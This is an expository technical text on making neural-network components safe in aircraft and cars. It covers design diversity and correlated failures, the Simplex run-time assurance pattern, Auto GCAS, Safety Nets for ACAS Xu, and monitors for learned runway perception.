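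A different *sensor* changes what the network receives. An infrared camera can work in the dark because it does not need visible light, but it is still an optical instrument, so thick cloud may block both it and the ordinary camera. The inputs differ more when the sensors use different *physical principles*. Radar measures reflected radio waves, and satellite navigation does not observe the runway at all. Littlewood and colleagues call this functional diversity and describe it as widespread in system design. Aircraft, for instance, carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical effects.

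Littlewood and Miller's formula shows why this is promising. Suppose a camera network is wrong on a tenth of low-sun approaches and a radar network on a tenth of approaches in heavy rain, and each condition affects 1 percent of approaches. If the two conditions never coincide, the networks are never wrong together. If they coincide as often as expected by chance, on one approach in 10,000, both networks are wrong on one approach in a million, the same rate as for independent errors.

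The networks may also encounter an unusual runway layout that neither saw in training. If it occurs on one approach in 10,000 and each network misreads it half the time, their individual error rates hardly change, but the joint error rate rises to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 26 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Using different sensors cannot fully compensate for gaps that both sets of training data share.

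Sensors that use different physical principles therefore seem most likely to reduce shared errors, and different random seeds seem least likely. This ranking rests mostly on reasoning about causes, because Li and colleagues compared neither seeds nor sensors. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reports that there is no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rate of even a single ML component. An engineer calculating a joint failure rate may therefore lack the individual failure rate p as well as the correlation ρ.

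### Comparing answers that never quite match

Voting also requires a way to decide whether two answers agree. Knight and Leveson's programs gave yes-or-no outputs, but those outputs depended on calculations with real numbers. Because rounding alone had caused apparent failures in an earlier experiment, Knight and Leveson gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers.

The problem is worse for networks that estimate a position. Suppose two networks each estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway centerline, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one meter. The difference between their estimates then has a standard deviation of 1.4 meters. An alarm that goes off when the estimates differ by more than 2 meters would do so on 16 percent of frames even when both networks were working normally. Raising the limit to 5 meters cuts this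 to 0.04 percent, which is still about 44 frames an hour at 30 frames a second. But one network could then be wrong by nearly 5 meters without triggering the alarm, even if the other were exactly right. If both were wrong by 20 meters in the same direction, no limit on the difference would reveal the error.

Object detectors produce lists, so the voter must first match the entries that refer to the same object. The designer must also decide whether the voter should accept an aircraft that only one network reports. Accepting it leads to more false alarms, while rejecting it leads to more missed aircraft.

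The right response to a disagreement depends on whether the system has a safe state. If it does, the system can enter that state without determining which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which run two different programs on different microprocessors. If the outputs differ by more than a set limit for longer than a set time, the system disconnects, and backup procedures allow a safe landing without it. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement turns the signals red.

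Two runway networks that give yes-or-no answers, each with an error rate of 10⁻³, disagree in 1.8 cases per thousand if their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Withholding the output when they disagree cuts the rate of wrong outputs from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, but makes the function unavailable almost twice as often as a single network would be wrong. This is a good trade if the pilot can simply go around, but not if the aircraft cannot fly without the function.

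This distinction was part of the dispute over the 1986 experiment. Joseph, one of the critics, said that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors at once. Knight and Leveson also counted it as a failure when a majority of versions failed in different ways, because the system then has no answer. They replied that a program that aborted every time would be perfectly reliable by Joseph's definition. Joseph's definition suits the railway signals, while Knight and Leveson's suits flight controls that have to keep working.

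Making outputs comparable can also reduce the diversity that voting depends on. In the UCLA experiment, the programs had to report intermediate results at fixed checkpoints so that the system could compare them and repair a faulty program. The researchers admitted that they had effectively chosen the intermediate values for the programmers. Sensors based on different physical principles pose a similar problem. A radar measures distance and speed directly, whereas a camera is better at showing an object's direction and type, and a voter can compare only what both provide.

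### What diversity gains anyway

Voting can still greatly reduce the failure rate when failures are correlated. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single programs failed on about 700 of the million tests on average, and groups of three voting together failed on about 40, a roughly 17-fold reduction. In the NASA experiment, the rate fell from 6,000 to 200 per million, a roughly 30-fold reduction. If failures had been independent, Knight and Leveson's groups of three would have failed on only about one test in a million.

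*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the reduction in failures from voting as a share of the reduction expected if failures were independent. For the failure rates in the 1986 experiment, this share is about 94 percent, because voting reduced the rate from 700 to 40, while independence predicts a reduction from 700 to one. That is a large reduction, but a safety assessor cares about the failures that remain, and there are about 40 times as many as independence predicts.

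Ron and colleagues tested voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs written by coding agents. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs. The remaining groups failed an average of about 416 times, close to the maximum of 419. Voting reduced failures by removing nearly all the mistakes made by only one program in a group, but it removed almost none of those shared by two.

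Diversity also protects against a single very bad version. The worst program failed 10,469 times, 25 times as often as the worst group. Littlewood and colleagues make the same argument for industrial software, where development processes produce uneven results and nobody knows in advance which product will be bad. Diversity may help with networks too, because a team cannot find a defect in a model's weights by reading them.

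Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diverse components as one layer of a "defense in depth", and say that such architectures can give strong assurance with only weak assumptions about the learned parts. This holds only if the layers rarely fail together, so a designer who assumes little about each network has to assume more about how their failures are related. The experiments with written programs support claiming a gain of perhaps ten or thirty times, which could be enough to bring a good network within a modest target, but they do not support calculating the combined error rate by multiplying the individual rates.

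Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether the gain is worth the cost. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 families, although certification did not depend on it. By 2001, no one had reported a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in such a system, but the single versions might have been reliable enough on their own.

Boeing used diverse processors on the 777 but rejected diverse software. Developing separate versions would have required restricting communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing considered that communication an important defense against mistakes in the requirements. Developers of learned components face the same choice. If two teams must work separately to keep their networks different, a team that notices a shortage of snow images in the training data cannot warn the other.

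## When can a conventional monitor make an untrusted network safe?

A second network that checks the first has to solve the same problem, so it tends to fail on the same hard cases. A monitor can check something simpler, such as whether a drone is still inside its permitted area, and engineers can write, review and test a conventional program for that. The architecture in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) is meant to keep any remaining unexpected behavior in the learned component from affecting safety.

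### The Simplex pattern

The best-known design of this kind is older than deep learning. Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It pairs an untrusted high-performance controller with a simple safe controller, the fallback, and a monitor decides which of the two is in charge. Each control cycle has four steps:

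1. The untrusted controller, which may contain a network, proposes a command.
2. The fallback computes its own command, so that it can take over at once.
3. The monitor checks whether the system is about to leave the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe.
4. The switch passes on the untrusted command if the check succeeds and the fallback's command if it fails.

*Certified Control* (2021) calls the set of states in the third step the recovery region, and the region's boundary is the switching condition. An aircraft in a steep dive 100 feet above the ground has not crashed yet, but no fallback can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to act while recovery is still possible.

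The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimized. A secondary controller, which uses the control laws of the older 747, keeps the airplane within the limits of that simpler design.

The fallback only has to keep the system safe, not do the untrusted controller's job. For example, a network might fly a drone along an efficient delivery route, while the fallback can only circle or land. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex. Engineers can therefore sometimes build a conventional fallback for a task that no conventional program performs well.

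Some versions do not require a proof that the fallback is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one in which the onboard computer repeatedly simulates what the fallback would do from the current state. The system can return at any time to the last simulated path that was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision. The proof relies on a model of how the aircraft moves, so an error in that model could make an unsafe path look safe.

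### Run-time assurance in aviation

The standards body ASTM International turned the pattern into an aviation standard in 2017. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers any function that has not gone through accepted development assurance, including machine learning. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says parts may suit crewed ones. The standard adds an input manager to the pattern, which checks data before they reach the monitor and the fallback. Engineers must develop the input manager, monitor, switch and fallback to the level set in the safety assessment.

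Fenn and colleagues compare run-time assurance with other patterns for building an ML component into an aircraft. The table lists the main patterns and a difficulty with each.

| Pattern | How it works | Difficulty with an ML component |
|---|---|---|
| Active monitor | A monitor disconnects the function or marks its output invalid | The aircraft loses the function at each intervention |
| Backup | A second function takes over when the first reports its own failure | Networks are poor at detecting their own errors |
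| Run-time assurance | A monitor switches to an assured fallback | Engineers must be able to specify what the monitor checks |
| Value overriding | A worst-case value replaces any output with high estimated uncertainty | A network can be wrong and report low uncertainty |
| Function modification | A fixed rule makes the output safer, for example by enlarging the box around a detected object | An object that the network missed has no box |
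| Input partitioning | Different channels handle different inputs | Every channel needs full assurance |

Run-time assurance combines the first two patterns, and Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that it works in aviation. They are more doubtful about using it with ML components, because the monitor would have to detect every failure condition of the component under all operating conditions. Certification rules separately determine how much a monitor lowers the assurance level that the component itself needs.

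### How good the monitor has to be

Let r be the rate of hazardous outputs from the network and c the monitor coverage, the probability that the monitor catches a hazardous output when one occurs. (ASTM uses "monitor coverage" differently, for the region of operation in which a monitor works.) If s is the rate of hazards that the switch and the fallback contribute, the system's hazard rate is

r × (1 − c) + s.

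Suppose a network produces one hazardous output per 100 hours and the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if the switch and fallback were perfect, the monitor could miss no more than one hazardous output in ten million.

Testing alone can hardly establish such a low miss rate. By the rule of three, the monitor would have to catch 30 million independent hazardous outputs without a miss. At one hazardous output per 100 hours, the network would need three billion flight hours to produce them, as long as it would take to test the whole system directly. Engineers can generate hazardous commands artificially, but they then have to show that these resemble the real ones.

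The advantage of a conventional monitor is that engineers can establish its coverage by reasoning. For example, a geofence monitor that compares a drone's position with the boundary ten times a second misses a violation only if its position data are wrong, its computer has failed or its code contains a mistake. Redundant sensors, hardware assurance and development assurance already deal with these causes, and none of them requires engineers to understand the network.

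Hardware failures in the monitor can also leave the network unchecked. Suppose the monitor's computer fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the crew tests it before each one-hour flight. On average, it would be out of action for five millionths of the flight time. Hazardous outputs from the network would then go unchecked at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 50 times the limit of 10⁻⁹. To meet that limit, the monitor would have to test itself about every 72 seconds.

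The fallback must meet an equally strict requirement. If it takes over once per 100 hours and fails with probability q each time, it contributes 0.01 × q hazards per hour. It may therefore fail no more than once in ten million takeovers, even if the monitor misses nothing. A tenfold improvement in the network relaxes both requirements tenfold. This supports ASTM's advice not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the untrusted function.

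### What the argument assumes

The first condition, which Goodloe raised, is a safety property that a program can check. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes a neural autopilot that flies in formation while a run-time assurance system prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence. Checking these two rules requires only positions and velocities. The researchers used a hazard analysis to find the safety constraints, because a monitor enforces only the rules it is given. A monitor with only these two rules, for example, would not prevent an aircraft from running out of fuel.

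The monitor also needs trustworthy inputs. Under ASTM's standard, the input manager first rejects values that make no sense. For example, a magnetometer might send its heading as a 32-bit number, which can run into the billions, but only values from 0 to 360 degrees are valid. The input manager then checks whether measurements agree with each other and with known models of motion. A reading that puts a drone a mile from where it was a second ago would fail this check.

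These checks do not help if the monitor relies on data from the network it checks. Fenn and colleagues warn that if the two share even the routine that prepares the raw data, that routine needs the same level of assurance as the monitor. In Ancel (2024), a paper on NASA flight tests of unmanned aircraft, the safety functions run independently of the unassured autopilot. There is very little room for shared errors. In the example above, the miss rate would be ten times too high if just one hazardous output in a million coincided with a wrong position in the monitor. The difficulty is much greater for a monitor that has to find the runway or other traffic in a camera image, because it has to solve the same problem as the network.

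The time and distance needed to turn away determine where the monitor has to intervene. Suppose a drone flies straight at its boundary at 50 meters per second. If detecting the problem, switching and rolling into the turn take two seconds, the drone covers 100 meters in that time. In a turn with 45 degrees of bank, it then covers another 255 meters toward the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. The monitor must therefore act at least 355 meters from the boundary, and earlier if there is wind or the position is uncertain.

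ASTM calls the outer limit the predefined bounds and the point of intervention the trigger threshold. Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. A fixed threshold is easy to check but wastes space. With another 100 meters of margin, a drone in a square area two kilometers on a side could use only the inner 30 percent. A threshold that varies with speed and heading makes much of the lost area usable, but the computer has to recalculate it continually, and ASTM warns that the result may be imprecise and need its own margin. One way to calculate it is real-time reachability, which uses the computing time available to work out where the system could go next.

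Finally, the fallback must be safe from every state in which it might take over. Climbing away is a good response to a doubtful landing in open country, but a narrow valley may have rising ground ahead. ASTM has designers work out where a monitor can detect misbehavior and where a fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and lets them use the system only where these two regions overlap. Designers must also make sure that the switch to the fallback does not itself cause harm, for example because it moves the control surfaces abruptly.

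### A monitor that has saved pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has the strongest service record of any system with this pattern. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as its first worked example, with the pilot as the untrusted function, since even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or pass out. The system lets the pilot fly until a crash is imminent, then hands control to an autopilot that pulls the aircraft up. It returns control once the flight path is clear of the terrain.

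*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested the system, describes a case in which a student pilot lost consciousness under high g-forces and the system flew the aircraft away from the ground.

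Auto GCAS meets the four conditions unusually well. Terrain does not move, so the system can compare the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map. The air above is nearly always clear for the fallback. The monitor works the same way whether the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious, and it would work the same way if a network were flying.

However, AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of crashes into the ground, which is far from what a catastrophic failure condition would require. That implies a miss rate of one in 50, which is 200,000 times the required one in ten million. If the system guarded a network that steered toward the ground once per 100 hours, the aircraft would crash about once in 5,000 hours. This miss rate is tolerable in the F-16 because pilots rarely put the aircraft on course to hit the ground. The saves do not establish the 98 percent either,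 because twelve successes without a failure would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 22 percent.

### What false alarms cost

A monitor that always switched to the fallback would have perfect coverage, but the network would be useless. Engineers have to trade coverage against false alarms, and frequent checks make that harder. If a monitor checked the system 30 times a second and each check had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it would raise a false alarm about every nine hours, or 11 for every real hazard in the example above. A fleet that flies three million hours a year would have more than 300,000 unnecessary takeovers in that time.

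False alarms also affect safety, because the fallback can fail during an unnecessary takeover. With this many takeovers, its permitted failure probability drops from one in ten million to about one in 120 million. An unexpected maneuver may also be dangerous in itself, especially near other aircraft.

Requiring three failed checks in a row would remove nearly all isolated false alarms and delay the monitor's response by only a fifteenth of a second. But it would not help if the false alarms had a lasting cause, such as a drifting position estimate. ASTM leaves the acceptable false-alarm rate to the designer, who should state it in the system's specification.

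How much a false alarm disrupts a mission depends on what happens after the fallback takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in traditional Simplex, the fallback then stays in control permanently. If the fallback can only land the drone, one false alarm ends the mission. Phan and colleagues let the network resume control when it is safe, and they retrain it during operation so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals. Retraining conflicts with the aviation practice of using frozen models, but control can be returned to a frozen network, and ASTM requires the monitor to support this.

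If the monitor returns control to the network too readily, the system may switch back and forth rapidly, which ASTM calls chattering. The usual remedy is to wait until the system is well inside the threshold before returning control. The aircraft then depends on the fallback for longer, so a fallback that is safe for 30 seconds may not be good enough.

### Safety Nets for collision avoidance

Engineers can build a different kind of monitor if they already have the correct answer for every input. They can run the network on every input, record its mistakes and override it only in those cases. Airborne collision avoidance nearly meets this condition.

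ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems, uses tables that its designers computed in advance. For each encounter with another aircraft, the tables score every possible maneuver, and the system advises the pilot to make the one with the highest score. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal maneuvers in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the tables, but a network that reproduces them imperfectly might advise a pilot to turn toward the other aircraft.

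A Safety Net corrects those mistakes in four steps:

1. Engineers train a network on every entry in the table.
2. They run the trained network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. They store each entry that it gets wrong, with the correct advice, in a smaller lookup table.
4. In flight, the system rounds the encounter to the nearest entry. It uses the advice in the lookup table if there is any, and the network's advice otherwise.

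The network never has to generalize to a new entry, so overfitting does no harm. A poor network is as safe as a good one but needs a larger lookup table. The miss rate on the entries is zero by construction, so engineers do not need a statistical bound such as the one EASA's objective LM-04 calls for.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested the method at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons worked best. It also helped to train them to give only the best advice instead of reproducing every score. The final versions had these properties:

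| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in all | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

HCAS and VCAS both fit in the memory of current avionics. On a workstation processor, HCAS took 20 microseconds to give its advice and VCAS took 46, while ACAS X needs a new answer only once a second. An avionics computer would be slower but still easily fast enough.

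Christensen and colleagues report a reduction in size of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. These figures are misleading because they compare the simplified systems with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs. HCAS has only 2.2 million entries, and an ordinary table with one byte of advice for each would take 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net. A VCAS table of the same kind would take 35 MiB, less than a sixth of the Safety Net's size. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS version to about 20 MiB, a modest saving. The study shows that the correction method works, but not that it saves much memory at this scale.

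### The earlier ACAS Xu controller

The idea came from a 2021 study by Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, who built a hybrid controller for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu. They divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, each covering a continuous range of positions and headings. They then used a formal verification tool to try to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box. They ran slower solvers on the boxes where this failed, and put any that remained unproven into the lookup table.

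The best versions agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 percent of cases. Christensen and colleagues report that their networks took up roughly 122 and 218 MB, while the lookup tables needed 162 and 39 kB. The proof was limited to encounters with fixed speeds and no time left before the closest approach. Within those limits it was stronger than the DLR result, because it covered every point in a box, whereas the DLR team checked only individual grid points.

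Fenn and colleagues are not convinced that such a hybrid improves safety. Each part handles inputs that the other does not, so neither can back up the other, and losing either means losing the function for some encounters. They regard the hybrid as effectively a single channel in which every part needs full assurance. A lookup table that covered all encounters could perform the whole function, so the reason to add a network is to save memory and power.

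### Where the guarantee stops

Real encounters fall between the grid points. The original ACAS X tables interpolate between neighboring entries, but the DLR version rounds to the nearest one. HCAS divides the other aircraft's bearing into steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change it by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 13,000 feet, a change of 4.5 degrees shifts the other aircraft's assumed position sideways by about 1,000 feet. The advice is then correct for a slightly different encounter, and although it may still be good for the real one, the comparison with the table does not show that.

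Engineers also have to repeat the comparison on the version of the network that will fly, because computers round differently. Running all 36.5 million VCAS entries would take about half an hour at the speeds measured on the workstation.

Size is a more serious obstacle. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 120 knots), while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering all ACAS Xu encounters would take about 1.2 billion table entries per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If the networks still got 99.65 percent right, each would leave 4.2 million mistakes to store. Even at 13 bytes per mistake, the most compact size the paper gives for HCAS, the mistakes of 40 networks would take up about 2.2 GB, more than four times the memory of the flight management computer. The networks might also do worse on the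 more complicated table. Christensen and colleagues accept that a production system would be considerably larger and present theirs as a demonstration of the method.

A Safety Net also reproduces any mistake in the original table. This is tolerable for collision avoidance, because designers can examine the table and simulate encounters with it before any network exists. Bloomfield and Rushby say that fault tolerance in general depends on well-defined safety requirements, since a system cannot otherwise detect an error. A runway detector has no table of correct answers, because perception lacks a complete specification.

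## What if the monitor must also interpret the scene?

An automatic braking system has to find obstacles in the road, and a landing system has to find the runway. A monitor that checks either system usually needs the same information. Unlike a geofence monitor, a monitor that looks for pedestrians or runways usually cannot rely on conventional instruments. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep networks.

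### Checking actions against a faulty model

Bloomfield and Rushby divide an autonomous system into two parts. The perception part builds a local model of where the road, vehicles and pedestrians are. The action part uses this model and rules about how things move to decide what to do. A conventional program can check the decision, for example by calculating whether the car can still stop before it reaches a pedestrian. But if the pedestrian is missing from the local model, the program will approve an action that hits them.

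Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard, their word for a monitor, does not depend on ML at all. A drone with a conventional geofence qualifies, but a self-driving car does not if its guard relies on a neural network to locate other road users, even if engineers have proved the guard's own code correct.

The local model can be wrong even when the sensors have detected the object. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The software that combined the sensors kept switching between these labels, so the car never determined her path. A guard that used the same model would also have lacked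 a reliable path for her. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers now combine sensors better, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for the result.

### The dependability and trustworthiness views

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to deal with the problem. In the *dependability* view, safety engineers minimize trust in ML by surrounding it with simpler parts that can be assured conventionally, as they have long done with commercial software of uncertain origin. In the *trustworthiness* view, they seek assurance for the ML component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. EASA's learning assurance belongs mostly to the trustworthiness view, as does the National Academies committee's finding that developers must redesign ML components to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operational design domain (ODD).

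Bloomfield and Rushby favor the dependability view but concede that it is not enough by itself. Guards for many systems have to perceive their surroundings, and often only ML can do that, so at least some confidence in the guard's own network has to be justified. They therefore treat the two views as ends of a spectrum and place a design according to how much its safety argument relies on the ML.

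They do not think the trustworthiness view can yet provide strong assurance for perception, partly because formal proofs work only for fairly simple networks. But they welcome careful training and testing as good practice, and they propose several ways to make a design rely less on the result.

### Ways to rely less on learned perception

The first is diversity, such as separate perception systems with different sensors or training data. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that groups of perception systems are more reliable than their individual members, but shared errors limit the gain. In their example, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set had included such a case, and several different networks could all have mishandled it.

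Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a better way to combine diverse sensors. The system would use its local model to predict the next sensor readings and investigate any large difference. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappeared, for example, the system could infer that something had moved in front of it, perhaps a white truck that the cameras could not distinguish from the clouds. They think this arrangement could justify modest confidence, but not enough for a system whose safety depends on perception alone.

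Using several layers of protection makes better use of systems in which we have only modest confidence. Nuclear power plants have an operating control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system with the strongest assurance. The limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns rarer, while the safety case depends on the shutdown system. A car could similarly have a main driving system, a second learned system that looks only for danger, and a conventional emergency brake.

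Suppose the main system gets into a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and the second system resolves nine in ten. The emergency brake then has to act only once in 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, 30 independent dangerous cases without a miss would be enough to support the nine-in-ten figure. But if the second system uses the main system's local model, it will miss the same pedestrians the main system misses, so it needs its own perception. This could be simpler because it does not have to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian.

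Nuclear plants show that layering works with conventional software and a reliable last layer. The evidence for cars is weaker because emergency braking is less complete than a reactor shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current braking systems prevented rear-end collisions fairly well but did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections.

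Another remedy is to have the network support its output with information that a simple program can check. For example, a landing network could output the positions of the runway's four corners, and a conventional program could check whether they fit the runway's known dimensions. The program only has to do geometry because the network still does the hard part of finding the corners. Researchers have tested this check on runway images, with the results described below.

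The last remedy is to divide the operating conditions into very narrow domains, or micro-ODDs, each with its own conventional guard. In slow traffic, the guard could use radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it could use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and reduce speed early. Each guard would have an easier job, but the car would need a reliable way to tell which domain it was in. Bloomfield and Rushby say it is "conceivable" that software could do this without ML, but they do not base this on test results. Designers can also simplify the surroundings. For instance, a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track would not need sophisticated perception.

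### Detecting when a network is unreliable

When a monitor cannot determine the right answer, it can still check for signs that the network's answer is unreliable. The usual signs are high uncertainty, an unfamiliar input, and conditions outside the ODD.

*Uncertainty estimates* are useful because a system can act on them. If a car cannot identify an object 100 meters ahead, it can slow down until the cameras have a better view. Uncertainty can come from the input, as when haze blurs the runway, or from gaps in what the network has learned. One way to estimate the second kind is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with different neurons switched off each time. Forsberg and colleagues cite a comparison in which every method tested beat the network's ordinary confidence score. None was best overall,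 and the more cautious methods also rejected more correct answers.

The National Academies committee wants these estimates to be calibrated, so that answers given with 99 percent confidence are right 99 percent of the time. But calibration describes an average. If 1 percent of images show fog and the network is wrong on all of those and no others, it can report 99 percent confidence on every image and still be perfectly calibrated. The calibration also holds only for data like those used to measure it.

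*Novelty detection* compares an input's internal representation in the network with those of known inputs. The committee calls it "never perfect" because networks learn only the features that their training task requires. If a network can distinguish trucks from pedestrians by size alone, it may represent an unfamiliar truck-sized machine just as it represents a truck, and the detector will not flag it. Luettig and colleagues' green LED may have gone unflagged for a similar reason.

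Engineers can test a novelty detector by withholding some known kinds of object from training and checking whether it flags them. If it flags 300 out of 300 independent examples, the rule of three bounds its miss rate at 1 percent, but only for new objects like those in the test. The committee points out that nobody can check before deployment whether the test objects resemble the new ones the system will meet in service.

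*ODD detection* is easier when instruments can measure the boundary. Satellite navigation can show whether a car is on an approved highway, but detecting fog may require a camera and another network, which will make errors of its own. Engineers train such a detector on examples of all the ways the system might leave its ODD. They assume they have thought of every way, and the committee says no one can check this assumption before deployment either. Even a perfect ODD detector would not replace novelty detection, because new kinds of vehicle can appear on an approved highway in good weather.

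A dependability argument uses these detectors as monitors, and a trustworthiness argument requires them to confirm that performance guarantees like those of Cima and colleagues still apply.

### A monitored landing system

In 2020, Forsberg and colleagues combined many of these ideas in a design for a vision-guided approach. It has an ordinary camera and two infrared cameras that work at different wavelengths, to cope better with snow, fog and heavy rain. A preprocessing unit merges their images for the main network, which first looks for the runway. At that stage the network must avoid mistaking a highway for a runway. Closer to the ground, it loads a second set of weights and looks for debris or vehicles, when the greater danger is missing something. The design surrounds the main network with other parts:

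- an uncertainty detector, which has its own monitor;
- a small network that looks for the effects of hardware faults;
- a history monitor that compares each output with earlier ones;
- a conventional program that looks for the lines of the runway's outline;
- a redundant system that protects against faults affecting identical parts together.

Forsberg and colleagues had built only a small part of this design, and they judged that a real implementation would be "extremely difficult". The main network is hard to design because engineers cannot train or test it on every possible image. The monitors are also hard to design, because the best ones are often neural networks that need their own training data, assurance and protection from hardware faults. Each addition complicates the system, whereas safety engineers try to keep systems simple. Forsberg and colleagues concluded that neural networks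 are worth using in safety-critical systems only where the benefit is greatest.

### Checking the runway's geometry

Researchers have since turned several of these monitors into working software. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, by researchers at Stanford and an Airbus subsidiary, describes a network that locates the four corners of a runway and estimates the uncertainty of each coordinate. On the validation images, the best version had a mean error of 0.5 pixels. This precision matters because a runway several kilometers away may be less than ten pixels wide. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of meters.

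A conventional program then checks the corners with a method adapted from satellite navigation:

1. It finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the reported corners and the runway's known dimensions.
2. It calculates where the corners should appear in the image from that position.
3. It measures the differences between the calculated and reported corners, divides them by the predicted uncertainties, and adds up their squares.
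4. It rejects the output if the total is too large.

The researchers tested the check by moving corner points 184 meters to imitate a network that misjudges where the runway ends. The totals for these cases were clearly separate from those for normal outputs.

However, the check cannot detect a large class of errors. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude have six unknowns, so fitting them leaves only two independent ways to reveal an inconsistency. If the errors in all four corners together match the view from another position or attitude, the check accepts the wrong estimate. For example, if the network shifts all four corners sideways by the same amount, the result looks much like the view from an aircraft that has turned slightly. The researchers acknowledge that the check becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated, and that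 it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. Adding more runway markings would give the check more coordinates to compare.

The false-alarm rate is very sensitive to the uncertainty estimates. If the predicted errors are right, the probability that the total exceeds a limit t is e^(−t/2), so a limit of 27.6 produces one false alarm in a million frames. The researchers found that their network was somewhat overconfident and suggested increasing its predicted standard deviations by about 20 percent. If the true standard deviations are 20 percent larger than predicted, the same limit produces about 68 false alarms in a million frames. At 30 frames a second, that is about seven an hour instead of one every nine hours.

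The test also did not cover finding the runway, because the researchers had cropped every image to include it. They say the method still needs validation on real-world images.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on the earlier step of finding the runway. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an output as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that did not overlap the true box closely enough. By this strict standard, 20.2 percent of the outputs were wrong.

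The first monitor checked the ODD by comparing the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach. The second looked for unusual images, using their brightness, color saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. The third compared values inside the detector with those recorded for correct detections during training. The first three columns of figures in the table are shares of all images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among the outputs that the monitors accepted.

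| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
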